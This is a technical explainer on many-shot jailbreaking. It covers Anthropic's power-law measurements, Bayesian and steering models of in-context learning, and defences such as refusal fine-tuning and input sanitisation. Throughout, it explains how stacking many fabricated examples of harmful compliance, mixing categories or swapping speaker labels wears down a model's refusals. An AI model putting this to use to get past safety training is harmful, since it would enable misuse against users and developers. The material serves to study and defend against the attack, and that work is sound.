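An attacker who wants dangerous information may not have any examples of it. Anthropic therefore tested prompts that gave examples from other categories before a request about deception. The attack failed when all the examples were about discrimination, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with examples of deception.

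The model seems to have learned something broader than "answer questions on this topic". Examples in which an invented assistant answers only questions about discrimination can be read as a rule about discrimination, but a rule of answering everything fits better if the assistant answers many kinds of questions. But the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of similarity, because the mixed examples may also have included requests that resemble deception more closely than discrimination does.

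Deception was also a favourable case for the attack. In most categories where Anthropic left the request's topic out of the examples, the attack became less effective, although success still rose with the number of shots. In the HarmBench experiments, examples from the same category as the request helped most when there were few of them.

### Measuring the probability of a harmful answer

Success rates reveal little when successes are rare. Claude 2.0 answered none of the violent or hateful requests after one shot and none after 16, so the rate can't show whether the additional 15 examples had any effect. Anthropic therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer:

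NLL = average of −log P(a | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q)

Here q is the final request, a is a harmful answer to q that the researchers already had, and the n earlier pairs are the shots. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its NLL is the sum of the tokens' NLLs. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer has a probability of 0.2 and an NLL of 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.69 ≈ 1.6 nats.

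Measuring this takes little compute because the causal mask lets one pass over a prompt with 100 pairs give the likelihood of the second answer after one shot, the third after two, and so on up to the hundredth.

The drawback is that NLL measures how likely the model is to produce one particular text. For a yes/no question this hardly matters, since the undesirable answer is a single word. But an answer of several paragraphs could be written in many other ways, and in some of the malicious-use experiments its NLL was around 500 nats. If the NLL falls by 20 nats as examples are added, the model may have become more willing to comply, or it may have picked up the usual length, layout and phrasing of the answers. NLL doesn't distinguish between these, so for long answers the success rates are better evidence that refusal has weakened.

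### The power law

For each kind of behaviour, Anthropic found that the average NLL followed a power law in the number of shots n:

NLL = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve. At one shot, n^(−α) equals 1, so the NLL is C + K. A model with a stronger tendency to refuse has a larger C.

The exponent α sets how quickly the examples take effect. Each doubling of the number of shots multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). With α = 0.5, the factor is about 0.71, and with α = 0, the examples would have no effect.

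K is the floor that the NLL approaches as n grows. If K is 0, enough examples can bring the probability of the harmful answer as close to 100% as the attacker likes. If K is positive, the probability cannot exceed e^(−K).

In an invented case with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the NLL is 8/√4 = 4 nats at 4 shots and 8/√64 = 1 nat at 64 shots. The probability of the answer is e^(−NLL).

| Shots | NLL in nats | Probability of the harmful answer |
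|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Every fourfold increase in the number of shots halves the NLL, but the probability stays close to zero at first and then climbs. A model can therefore seem immune to 8 shots and fail at 128 without any sudden change inside it. If K were 1 instead of 0, the NLL at 64 shots would be 2 nats, a probability of 14%, and no number of shots could raise the probability above 37%.

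On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line when K = 0, because

log NLL = log C − α log n

The slope is −α, and the intercept is log C. Changing the speaker labels in the invented dialogue moved the intercept but left the slope nearly the same.

The formula also distinguishes defences that delay the attack from those that stop it. In the invented case, doubling C to 16 raises the number of shots needed to reach 1 nat from 64 to 256. Halving α to 0.25 instead raises it to 4,096. In Anthropic's experiments, fine-tuning raised the intercept but barely changed the exponent, while a warning placed around the prompt greatly reduced the attack's success rate.

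The curve's average NLL doesn't convert directly into an average success rate. If one answer has an NLL of 0 and another has 2, the average is 1 nat, which corresponds to 37%, but the average of the two probabilities (100% and 14%) is 57%. The formula also fails at zero shots, where it gives an infinite NLL. An appendix to the paper gives a "bounded" version that replaces n with 1 + n/n₀, where n₀ is another constant. This version fit the psychopathy results well even with few shots, although an extra constant makes any curve easier to fit.

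### Harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve

Anthropic suspected that the attack worked through the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. To test this, the researchers gave a model more and more examples from six harmless datasets, which covered logic, trivia, common sense, common misconceptions, ambiguous pronouns and fact-checking. The NLL of the correct answers also fell along power laws. Later the same month, Google DeepMind's *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) reported significant gains on a wide variety of harmless tasks when the number of examples rose from a few to hundreds or thousands.

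Examples of trivia and examples of harmful compliance have similarly shaped effects, and the simplest explanation is that a model learns from both through the same process. There is no obvious reason why a process specific to jailbreaks would produce the same shape. Anthropic described the result as "some evidence" for a link. It also said that if the same circuits are responsible for jailbreaks and ordinary learning from examples, it may be difficult to protect a model from the attack without making it worse at learning useful tasks.

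The researchers added a theoretical argument, using a toy model that simplifies the task-vector account. In the toy model, early layers condense each shot into a vector vᵢ at its last token. One attention head averages these vectors, and the later layers use the average to answer the final question:

h = (1/n) Σ vᵢ

The examples differ, so an average over a few of them is noisy. Its variance falls in proportion to 1/n, which means that 64 examples leave one-sixteenth of the variance that 4 examples leave. Small errors in opposite directions cancel out on average, and the remaining effect on the probability of success is proportional to the variance:

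expected success ≈ limit + c/n

where c is a constant, negative if noise makes success less likely. This is a power law with an exponent of 1. It also suggests why a model might keep changing after the first handful of examples, which the early studies of task vectors did not explain. Each further example makes the average a little less noisy.

However, the toy model doesn't fit the attack measurements well. Its formula is accurate only when the average is already close to its limit. It also predicts that each further example matters less than the one before, but Claude 2.0's success rates on malicious requests stayed near zero up to 16 shots and rose mostly after that. In the simplest version of the model, the exponent is always 1, while the exponents Anthropic fitted to real models varied. The researchers left tests of the proposed mechanism to future work.

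### Does a shared curve mean a shared mechanism?

In one sense, many-shot jailbreaking is in-context learning by definition, and Anthropic called it a special case. But similar curves are only weak evidence that the circuits a model uses to learn a harmless task from examples also overcome its refusals.

Many different processes produce power laws. Even in the toy model, Anthropic found a second source of a 1/n term. Attention heads usually put some weight on the marker at the start of a prompt, and the marker's share of the attention shrinks roughly as 1/n as examples accumulate. This dilution is separate from the averaging out of differences between examples, but it gives a curve of the same form. A formula with three adjustable constants can also fit many curves that fall smoothly and level off.

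The comparison also involved different models. The attacks targeted chat models, but the harmless tasks ran on Claude 2.0's base model, which had not had the training that produces most refusals. The results on harmless tasks therefore show how examples affect next-token prediction, but not how they interact with the trained refusal that the attack has to overcome.

These experiments also did not separate the effect of the number of examples from that of prompt length, since the two rise together. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined long contexts as a source of vulnerability in their own right in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. The examples about discrimination are some evidence that length is not the whole explanation, because the attack failed with them even as the prompts grew longer.

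One experiment did examine a model's internal activations. Anthropic replaced the usual user and assistant labels with unrelated words, then measured the activations at those words along a direction that separates the two roles. Over the first few turns, the activations moved towards the correct role, even when the conversation began with the roles in an unusual order. The model had learned from the prompt alone which word stood for which speaker. This is in-context learning of the dialogue format, but Anthropic used sampled test conversations and did not track refusal.

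A direct test would be to identify the attention heads that a chat model needs for harmless few-shot tasks, remove them, and check whether harmful examples lose their effect too. The test would need a control for general damage, since a model that can no longer write coherent answers would also produce fewer harmful ones. The 2024 paper includes no such test.

### The effect of model size

If the attack depends on in-context learning, models that learn better from examples should be more vulnerable to it. Anthropic compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning, and fitted a power law to each model's results. The larger models tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and their power laws had larger exponents.

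A modest difference in the exponent can greatly change how many shots an attacker needs. In the invented case, with C = 8, reaching 1 nat takes 64 shots when α = 0.5 but only 16 when α = 0.75. The researchers found the trend worrying because larger models could also do more harm if they comply.

The result fits the in-context learning explanation, but an appendix complicates it. There the researchers studied an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they could describe the results with a single exponent for all sizes:

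NLL = C × (1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K(N)

Here N is the number of parameters. A larger model has a lower floor K, so it gives the right answer more probability however many examples it sees, but it doesn't learn faster from them. This formula did not hold for the psychopathy questions. So whether larger models learn faster in context seems to depend on the task, and Anthropic did not explain why.

The comparison within the Claude 2.0 family is useful because the models came from one developer and had similar training. This similarity is also a reason not to extend the trend to later models, since a newer and larger model may have had quite different safety training.

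### Evidence on current models

A limited search found no published many-shot attack success rates for the most capable current models, though some may exist. *Cross Model Vulnerability to Involuntary In Context Learning Attacks IICL* (2026), from the security company Adversa AI, compares several attacks based on in-context learning across 100 combinations of model and reasoning mode from 17 vendors.

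Other evaluations give a rough picture of progress in resisting jailbreaks generally. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reported that single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. Attacks over several turns succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time, respectively. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker can react to the model's real replies, so the higher rates don't estimate how these models would respond to hundreds of invented examples. But a model that resists one form of attack well can still be much more vulnerable to another.

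Models also differ greatly. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that finding a jailbreak cost from $58 to more than $14,000, depending on the model. These figures assume a low-effort attacker, and expertise made some models much easier to break. Protection can also vary within one model. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A single many-shot success rate for a current model could hide such differences, as an average over the four categories would have for Claude 2.0.

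Earlier research had found that jailbreaks often make a model worse at the task it then performs. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and found that this loss shrinks as models improve. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model in the study, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. The study covers jailbreaks in general, but its recommendation also applies to many-shot attacks. When developers argue that a model is safe to release, they shouldn't assume that a jailbreak would make it much less capable.

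## Prior and evidence: Bayesian accounts of the many-shot curve

Anthropic's power law describes how the likelihood of a harmful answer rises with the number of examples, but it doesn't explain why. In Bayesian accounts, a model treats its prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is reading. The curve then depends on the prior, which is how much the model favours a behaviour before any examples, and on how much evidence each example adds. Safety training could in principle change either one, and which one it changes affects how long a prompt an attacker needs.

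### Inferring the task behind a prompt

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to interpret in-context learning this way, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). Xie and colleagues began by observing that a document usually keeps to one subject and format. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a language model has to infer what kind of document it is processing. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the concept.

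A prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was" is not a biography. The model can still infer the concept that the examples share, and continue with "Polish". In symbols:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), summed over concepts

Each concept implies its own prediction, and the model averages these predictions, giving more weight to concepts that are more probable given the prompt. Bayes' theorem supplies the weights:

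p(concept | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | concept) × p(concept)

The last factor is the prior, and the one before it is the likelihood, which measures how well the concept explains the prompt. Their product, rescaled so that the weights sum to one, is the posterior. Each new example multiplies the likelihood by another factor, so a concept that explains the examples even slightly better than the others eventually gets nearly all the weight.

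Prompts, however, don't look like training documents. A prompt may follow "German" with "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography would hardly ever do, and every such join between examples adds noise. Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that each example provides more information about the concept than the joins obscure. Longer examples help because they contain more tokens that distinguish one concept from another.

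Xie and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset, GINC, from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain in which an observer sees only the symbols that the states emit, not the states themselves. Each hidden Markov model in GINC represents a concept. Transformers trained on GINC learned in context, and so did LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. This ability largely depended on the concepts, and it suffered when Xie and colleagues removed them from the data. Larger networks also learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same training loss. The theory can't explain this because it assumes a model that fits its training data perfectly.

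### Which features of the examples count as evidence

If a prompt only helps a model locate a task it already knows, wrong answers in the examples shouldn't lower its accuracy much. Min and colleagues tested this, according to a post by the Stanford AI Lab, using 12 models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones from the same options lowered accuracy only slightly. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences, or the answer options with random English words, lowered it by up to 16 percentage points. The subject matter and the set of possible answers seem to have been more useful evidence than the pairing of inputs with answers.

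In a harder case for the theory, from the same post, GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports, a task it is unlikely to have seen in training. The model might have combined familiar concepts, such as classification and swapping labels, but the theory doesn't explain how. This gap probably matters less for many-shot jailbreaking, because training text already contains characters who answer questions they shouldn't.

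The theory can also give a quantitative explanation for why Anthropic's attack failed when every example was about discrimination. Suppose one concept is an assistant that answers four kinds of harmful question equally often, and a narrower one is an assistant that answers only questions about discrimination. Each discrimination example is then four times as likely under the narrower concept. Ten examples are 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. Anthropic did not test this explanation.

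### A scaling law from Bayes' theorem

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the idea into a formula for the whole curve. In the version with two tasks, the probability of the next example after n examples is

p = [ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the task the examples show and of its alternative. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of one such example under each task. The efficiency, K, sets how much of each example the model uses. At K = 1 each example counts as one full Bayesian update, and at K = 0.1 the model needs ten examples for the same effect.

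In a hypothetical case with two tasks, "comply" has a prior of 1% and "refuse" has a prior of 99%. A harmful answer has a probability of 0.9 under "comply" and 0.1 under "refuse".

| Shots if K = 1 | Shots if K = 0.1 | Posterior for "comply" | Probability that the next answer is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 10 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 20 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 30 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 40 | 99% | 89% |

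Each full update multiplies the odds of "comply" by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The posterior can approach 100%, but the probability of a harmful answer can't exceed P₊, which is 90% here.

The Bayesian account needs K because real models learn more slowly than an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. An assistant that reliably refuses would almost never give even one harmful answer, so a reasoner that took the invented dialogue at face value should need only an example or two to abandon the "refuse" hypothesis, whereas Claude 2.0 needed dozens.

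The law also gives the number of extra examples an attacker needs when training lowers the prior. If training makes the odds of "comply" ten times smaller, the attacker needs about one more example when K = 1, or about ten more when K = 0.1. Each further tenfold reduction adds the same number again.

### Tests on synthetic data

Arora and colleagues first fitted the law to small GPT-2-style transformers that they trained on text from five hidden Markov models. They drew equally from all five, so the priors should have been equal, and the fitted priors were roughly equal, though noisy. K rose with the length of the examples, as it should if longer examples are more informative.

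They compared the Bayesian law with Anthropic's power law, its bounded version and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. They measured error as the typical distance between the predicted and actual probabilities, divided by the average actual probability. When they fitted whole curves, all four formulas had similar errors, between 0.027 and 0.028. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve. This advantage disappeared when they fitted the first 10%, where the power law's average error across the five models was slightly lower, at about 0.042 compared with 0.044.

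A close fit to complete curves does not guarantee accurate prediction. A more flexible version of the Bayesian law, which let every task assign its own probability to examples from every other task, fitted the complete curves better than the simpler version did. But its error in predicting the rest of a curve from the first 5% was 0.182, nearly four times the simpler version's.

As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers then fine-tuned the transformers on text from only one of the five hidden Markov models, to try to suppress the other four. After a certain amount of fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to that model, and larger transformers needed more fine-tuning before this happened. A little fine-tuning changed the priors much more than the transformers' knowledge of the suppressed tasks, and examples in the prompt could still bring those tasks back. More fine-tuning reduced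 that knowledge too.

Direct preference optimisation affected the transformers' knowledge more widely, lowering the per-example probabilities of all five tasks, including the favoured one. All the formulas fitted worse as this training continued, so it had changed the curve's shape as well as its starting point. Whether training alters only the prior may therefore depend on the method and the amount of training.

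### Chat models and their base models

Arora and colleagues also tested seven Gemma and Llama chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They used yes/no questions about psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), two benchmarks of ordinary reasoning, and a many-shot attack built from HarmBench questions. The average errors were 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the plain power law. The logistic curve's small advantage over the Bayesian law was statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore claimed only that language models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, not that they had proven the models are Bayesian learners.

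The errors differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On the personality questions, the Bayesian law's error ranged from 0.008 to 0.109, depending on the model and the trait. On HarmBench it ranged from 0.19 to 1.21. An error above 1 means that the typical miss was larger than the average probability the law was meant to predict. The other formulas did about as badly, so none of them fit HarmBench, the dataset closest to a real attack, very well. Even on HarmBench, the researchers measured only the probability of a fixed opening phrase, and a model could comply without using it.

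Arora and colleagues fitted the law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after chat training. The chat version, Instruct, had lower priors than the base model on the HarmBench attack and all three personality traits, but with enough examples both versions' posteriors approached 100%. They concluded that instruction tuning changes a model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge of them. On this view, refusal training lowers the probability the model initially assigns to harmful compliance being what the prompt calls for, and examples raise it.

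The results don't fully support the claim that only the prior changed, because the other fitted quantities changed too. On HarmBench, the per-example probability fell from 0.85 in the base model to 0.39 in Instruct. This number is the ceiling of the curve, so chat training seems to have limited how likely the opening phrase could become, however many examples came before it. On the personality questions, the per-example probabilities rose from 0.53–0.63 to at least 0.98, while K fell by more than half. These changes partly offset each other, because the evidence from an example depends on both K and the ratio of P₊ to P₋. The base model also did worse near the end of long prompts, which may have distorted its fitted values.

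The posterior saturates partly because of the formula. As long as the prior isn't exactly zero and the examples fit one task better than the other, the posterior for that task must approach 100% as n grows. The informative result is that this happened within the prompt lengths the researchers tested.

### Why later examples might count for less

In this law, each example adds the same amount of evidence. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) develops a version in which evidence accumulates ever more slowly, but applies it to training, not prompts.

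They trained small transformers on three kinds of problem. In one, an urn holds balls of several types, and the network predicts the next draw from the earlier ones. It can do this by inferring which training urn the draws come from, or by allowing for any possible urn and relying mainly on the draws so far. Both are Bayesian methods with different priors. They resemble the two solutions, memorised tables and counting, that Gibson and colleagues later traced to separate circuits in transformers trained on Markov chains.

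Wurgaft and colleagues modelled a network's output as a weighted average of the two methods. The log odds of the memorising method after N steps of training are

log odds = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β

ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data. ΔK^β is a penalty for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each method requires. The exponent 1 − α is below 1, so each training step adds less evidence than the one before. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the evidence, so networks use the more general method. Later, the evidence can outweigh the penalty, and they switch to memorising.

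With three adjustable numbers for each kind of problem, the formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, even under training conditions it had not been fitted to. It also correctly predicted that the time until the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of training tasks. None of this required access to the networks' weights.

### Combining examples with steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used the same slowing evidence for examples in a prompt, with N now standing for the number of shots. They compared a target concept, such as a psychopathic persona, with everything else. If p is the probability of an answer that matches the persona, then

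log [p/(1 − p)] = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The left side is the log odds, which is 0 when p is 50%, negative below that and positive above. On the right, b is the prior and γN^(1−α) is the evidence from the examples. The term a·m is the effect of activation steering, where m is the steering strength and a measures how strongly the model responds to it. A negative m steers away from the persona.

To recover the probability, apply the standard sigmoid function:

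p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

The sigmoid is S-shaped, so the same step in log odds changes p very little near 0% or 100% and much more near 50%.

Bigelow and colleagues based their assumption that later examples add less evidence on observed power laws, including Anthropic's. The exponent does not come from Bayes' theorem, under which an ideal reasoner gives the hundredth example as much weight as the first if examples are independent once the task is known. If the nth example instead contributes an amount proportional to n^(−α), N examples together contribute roughly in proportion to N^(1−α).

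The steering term is based instead on the assumption that the model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. Adding m times that direction should then change the log odds by a fixed amount, whatever examples the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues therefore describe steering as changing the prior.

### The crossover point

The crossover is the number of shots at which the persona becomes more likely than not. Setting the log odds to zero gives

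N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In an invented case with b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, the log odds are −6 + √N, which reaches zero at 36 shots. Lowering b to −9 moves the crossover to 81 shots, while halving γ instead moves it to 144.

| Shots | b = −6, γ = 1 | b = −9, γ = 1 | b = −6, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| 16 | 12% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 36 | 50% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
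| 81 | 95% | 50% | 18% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 95% | 50% |

Lowering the prior and reducing γ look equally good at 36 shots, at 4.7% each. The lower prior looks far better with no examples, but the smaller γ does with long prompts. If the context window holds 100 examples, only the smaller γ puts the crossover beyond that limit. Tests with short prompts could therefore lead a developer to choose the lower prior, which protects less well against long prompts.

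Steering adds a·m to the prior term b in the formula. With b = −6, steering away from the persona with a·m = −3 raises the crossover to 81, as would training that lowered b to −9. This is the basis for using steering as a protection while a model runs. Steering towards the persona with a·m = 2 lowers the crossover to 16.

Lowering the prior has a different effect under the law of Arora and colleagues, because its evidence grows linearly with the number of shots. If the log odds start at −6 and cross zero at 36 shots, each example adds 1/6, so lowering the start to −9 moves the crossover only to 54 shots. Two formulas that match on the first part of a curve can therefore give different predictions of how far a lower prior delays the crossover.

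### How well the formula predicted behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of persona questions, one each for psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each set had 1,000 yes/no questions, and "yes" matched the persona for half of them, so a model couldn't succeed by always giving the same answer. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

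They built each steering vector from the difference between average activations on answers that matched the persona and on answers that didn't, and added it at the layer where it worked best. They then measured the probability of the matching answer with 0 to 128 shots and many steering strengths, averaging over 100 random sets of examples for each combination. For each model and persona, they fitted four parameters to 725 of these averages.

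On Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98. Predicted and actual crossover points correlated at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma, and at 0.91 for Qwen.

In a further test on Llama-3.1-70B, the held-out correlation was again 0.98, and the model took on the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.96 on a three-label task where models had to learn the wrong names for positive, neutral and negative sentences, and 0.87 for traits that the models already tended to show.

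The finding that steering and examples add in log odds is more informative than the fit of any single curve. In the experiments, steering mostly shifted the curves sideways, so a model steered towards the persona adopted it after fewer examples. If steering had changed how much each example counted, it would have changed the steepness of the curves.

This held only for moderate steering, which on Llama-3.1-8B meant strengths between −3 and 3 for the three harmful personas and a range half as wide for the two nihilist ones. With stronger steering, the answers drifted towards 50% however many examples the prompt contained, probably because the vector had pushed the activations outside the range in which the model works normally. On another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues could not tell whether that model represents the concepts differently or whether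 their method had failed to find the right direction.

The researchers left out steering strengths but still fitted the formula to every number of shots, so the correlations don't show whether results from 20 shots are enough to predict the behaviour at 128. That prediction would be more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a longer context window is safe. The formula also doesn't predict when a particular prompt will succeed, because the researchers fitted averages. If some sets of examples abruptly change a model's answers after 10 shots and others after 60, the average can still be smooth.

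More importantly for many-shot jailbreaking, one-word replies to personality questions are weak evidence about harmful free text. The steering vectors also represented personas, not refusal, so these experiments don't show that the effects of examples and the refusal direction add up in the same way.

### What a good fit can show about mechanism

A formula for behaviour can rule out some mechanisms. Any account of these persona experiments has to explain why examples have diminishing effects in log odds and why moderate steering shifts the curve without greatly changing its shape. Arora and colleagues used a similar argument against Anthropic's toy model, in which averaging over examples produces a power law. Because curves that level off at both ends tend to fit real models better, they concluded that the toy model can't be the real mechanism. But the differences in error were small, and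 Anthropic had already said its toy model holds only near the end of the curve.

The Bayesian formula's fit to the many-shot curve doesn't establish which mechanism produces it. Transformers and LSTMs both learned in context on GINC, although LSTMs have no attention heads. Task vectors could carry the posterior, as they seem to in the small networks that Gibson and colleagues studied, but a different circuit with the same outputs would fit the formula equally well. The model also may not represent prior and evidence separately. The two add in log odds, so a steering vector that raised the prior and one that imitated a fixed number of extra examples could give the same curve.

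A more direct test of whether a model is Bayesian is whether its current forecast equals the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing more data. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. For example, a consistent forecaster who expects to raise the chance of rain from 30% to 50% after seeing tomorrow's data would raise it now. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this property when the order of the examples carries no information, and that their in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian. A model that fails this test could still follow an S-shaped curve.

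Wurgaft and colleagues argue that whether a method is optimal depends on the prior and limits one assumes. For example, their general method is optimal for the wider range of tasks from which the training tasks came, though not for the training tasks themselves. Because these assumptions can vary, the Bayesian approach can account for many results, but it is also harder to refute unless researchers fix the assumptions before they look at the data.

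One experiment by Bigelow and colleagues suggests that their formula, which treats the steering direction as fixed, is incomplete. They recomputed the steering vector for psychopathy from prompts that already contained examples. Its direction changed sharply after the first example, and vectors from longer prompts had a weaker effect than the original when scaled to the same magnitude. Examples may therefore change how the model represents the persona as well as how probable the persona is.

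## Training models to resist many-shot attacks

A developer can fine-tune a model to refuse at the end of many-shot attacks. How much this protects the model depends on which parameter it changes in Anthropic's power law, NLL = C × n^(−α) + K, where NLL is the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer and n is the number of examples in the prompt. A higher C makes the first harmful answer less likely, while a lower α reduces the effect of each further example.

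If K is 0, the number of shots that brings the NLL down to a level L is

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

Doubling C therefore multiplies the number of shots required by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α = 0.5, 16 when α = 0.25 and 1,024 when α = 0.1. Anthropic accepted that this delay might be enough for a model with a limited context window, but the longest windows grew about 250-fold between early 2023 and April 2024. At α = 0.5, C would have to become about 16 times as large to offset that growth. Attackers can also lower C by combining the examples with another jailbreak. Only an α close to 0, or a high enough floor K, protects a model at every length.

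### Anthropic's fine-tuning tests

Anthropic first examined ordinary safety training, with no many-shot attacks in the data, and measured the curve at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As training went on, C rose and harmful answers became less likely, but the exponent did not fall. Anthropic published these results as curves without fitted values, so readers can only roughly estimate the size of the change. For insults, the NLLs ranged from roughly 100 to 120 nats during supervised fine-tuning and from roughly 100 to 160 nats during reinforcement learning.

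Part of the rise could have been unrelated to refusal, because reinforcement learning can make a model's probabilities more extreme, which raises the NLL of any answer the model doesn't favour. To check this, the researchers varied the softmax temperature, which controls how extreme the probabilities are, and measured the NLL of the insults again. The best temperature lowered the intercept by much less than training had raised it.

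"Many-shot Jailbreaking" then trained models on the attack itself. For supervised fine-tuning, the prompts had 1 to 10 shots, covered every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, and always ended with a harmless answer. Training ran for up to about a billion tokens, and the test prompts had up to 30 shots. For reinforcement learning, the paper used a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to 10 shots. A preference model then penalised harmful answers.

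Both methods again raised C, left α largely unchanged, and did not significantly shift K. Increasing the share of attack prompts to up to half of the reinforcement learning data made no qualitative difference.

After enough supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples no longer made a harmless final answer more likely, and the slope of the curve for harmless answers went to zero. The model presumably already gave such answers by default, so the examples had little effect. Harmful examples still moved it away from that default about as fast as before.

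These tests measured only the NLL of fixed harmful answers, which was around 250 to 330 nats for harmful requests in the targeted tests. With answers this long, the NLL may fall partly because the model picks up the style of the examples, so the unchanged slope is weaker evidence that refusals fail than a rising success rate would have been.

### Training that flattened the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Ackerman and Panickssery got a more encouraging result with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks with 8 to 49 answers to harmful questions, or 8 to 65 insults, followed by a refusal or a polite answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

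They combined this with input sanitisation, in which the company hosting a model removes from user input the tokens that mark the user's and the assistant's turns. An attacker then has to invent other labels for the two speakers. Half of the attacks in the training data used the real markers, and the other half used invented labels.

The table shows the share of replies that two judge models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, rated appropriate. The prompts had 48 shots, except in the third set of harmful requests, where they had 28. Where the two models' ratings gave different shares, the table lists both.

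| Test set | Original model | Fine-tuned | Original, sanitised | Fine-tuned, sanitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 (source used in training) | 54–56% | 98% | 99% | 97–98% |
| Harmful requests 2 (new source) | 71% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests 3 (new source) | 78–79% | 96% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Insults (source used in training) | 3–4% | 97–100% | 27–46% | 98–99% |

Fine-tuning worked about as well on the two new sources as on the familiar ones. On a graph with logarithmic scales, it also changed the slope for insults from −0.013 to 0.001. Both new sources ended up with slightly positive slopes, meaning that additional harmful examples made the harmful answer less likely.

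The first set of harmful requests was an exception. Its slope was still −0.011 after fine-tuning, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the model would begin to fail at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. For this set, the training seems only to have delayed the attack, although the projection extends a line well beyond the longest prompt they tested.

Sanitisation alone stopped nearly all attacks in the three sets of harmful requests, but not in the set of insults. This result may not hold for stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspected that a model this small resisted partly because it couldn't interpret the invented labels. When Anthropic changed the labels in attacks on Claude 2.0, the attacks became, if anything, more effective.

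Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to help the model tell real assistant messages from fake ones. They added vectors for the two roles to its activations, both while it ran and during fine-tuning. The vectors either had no useful effect or also disrupted normal use of the context, and adding them during training did not reliably beat fine-tuning alone. Another variant also trained the model to predict some of the fake assistant's harmful replies, which flattened the slopes very effectively. They abandoned it because the model might have learned to produce such replies itself.

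### The cost in ordinary ability

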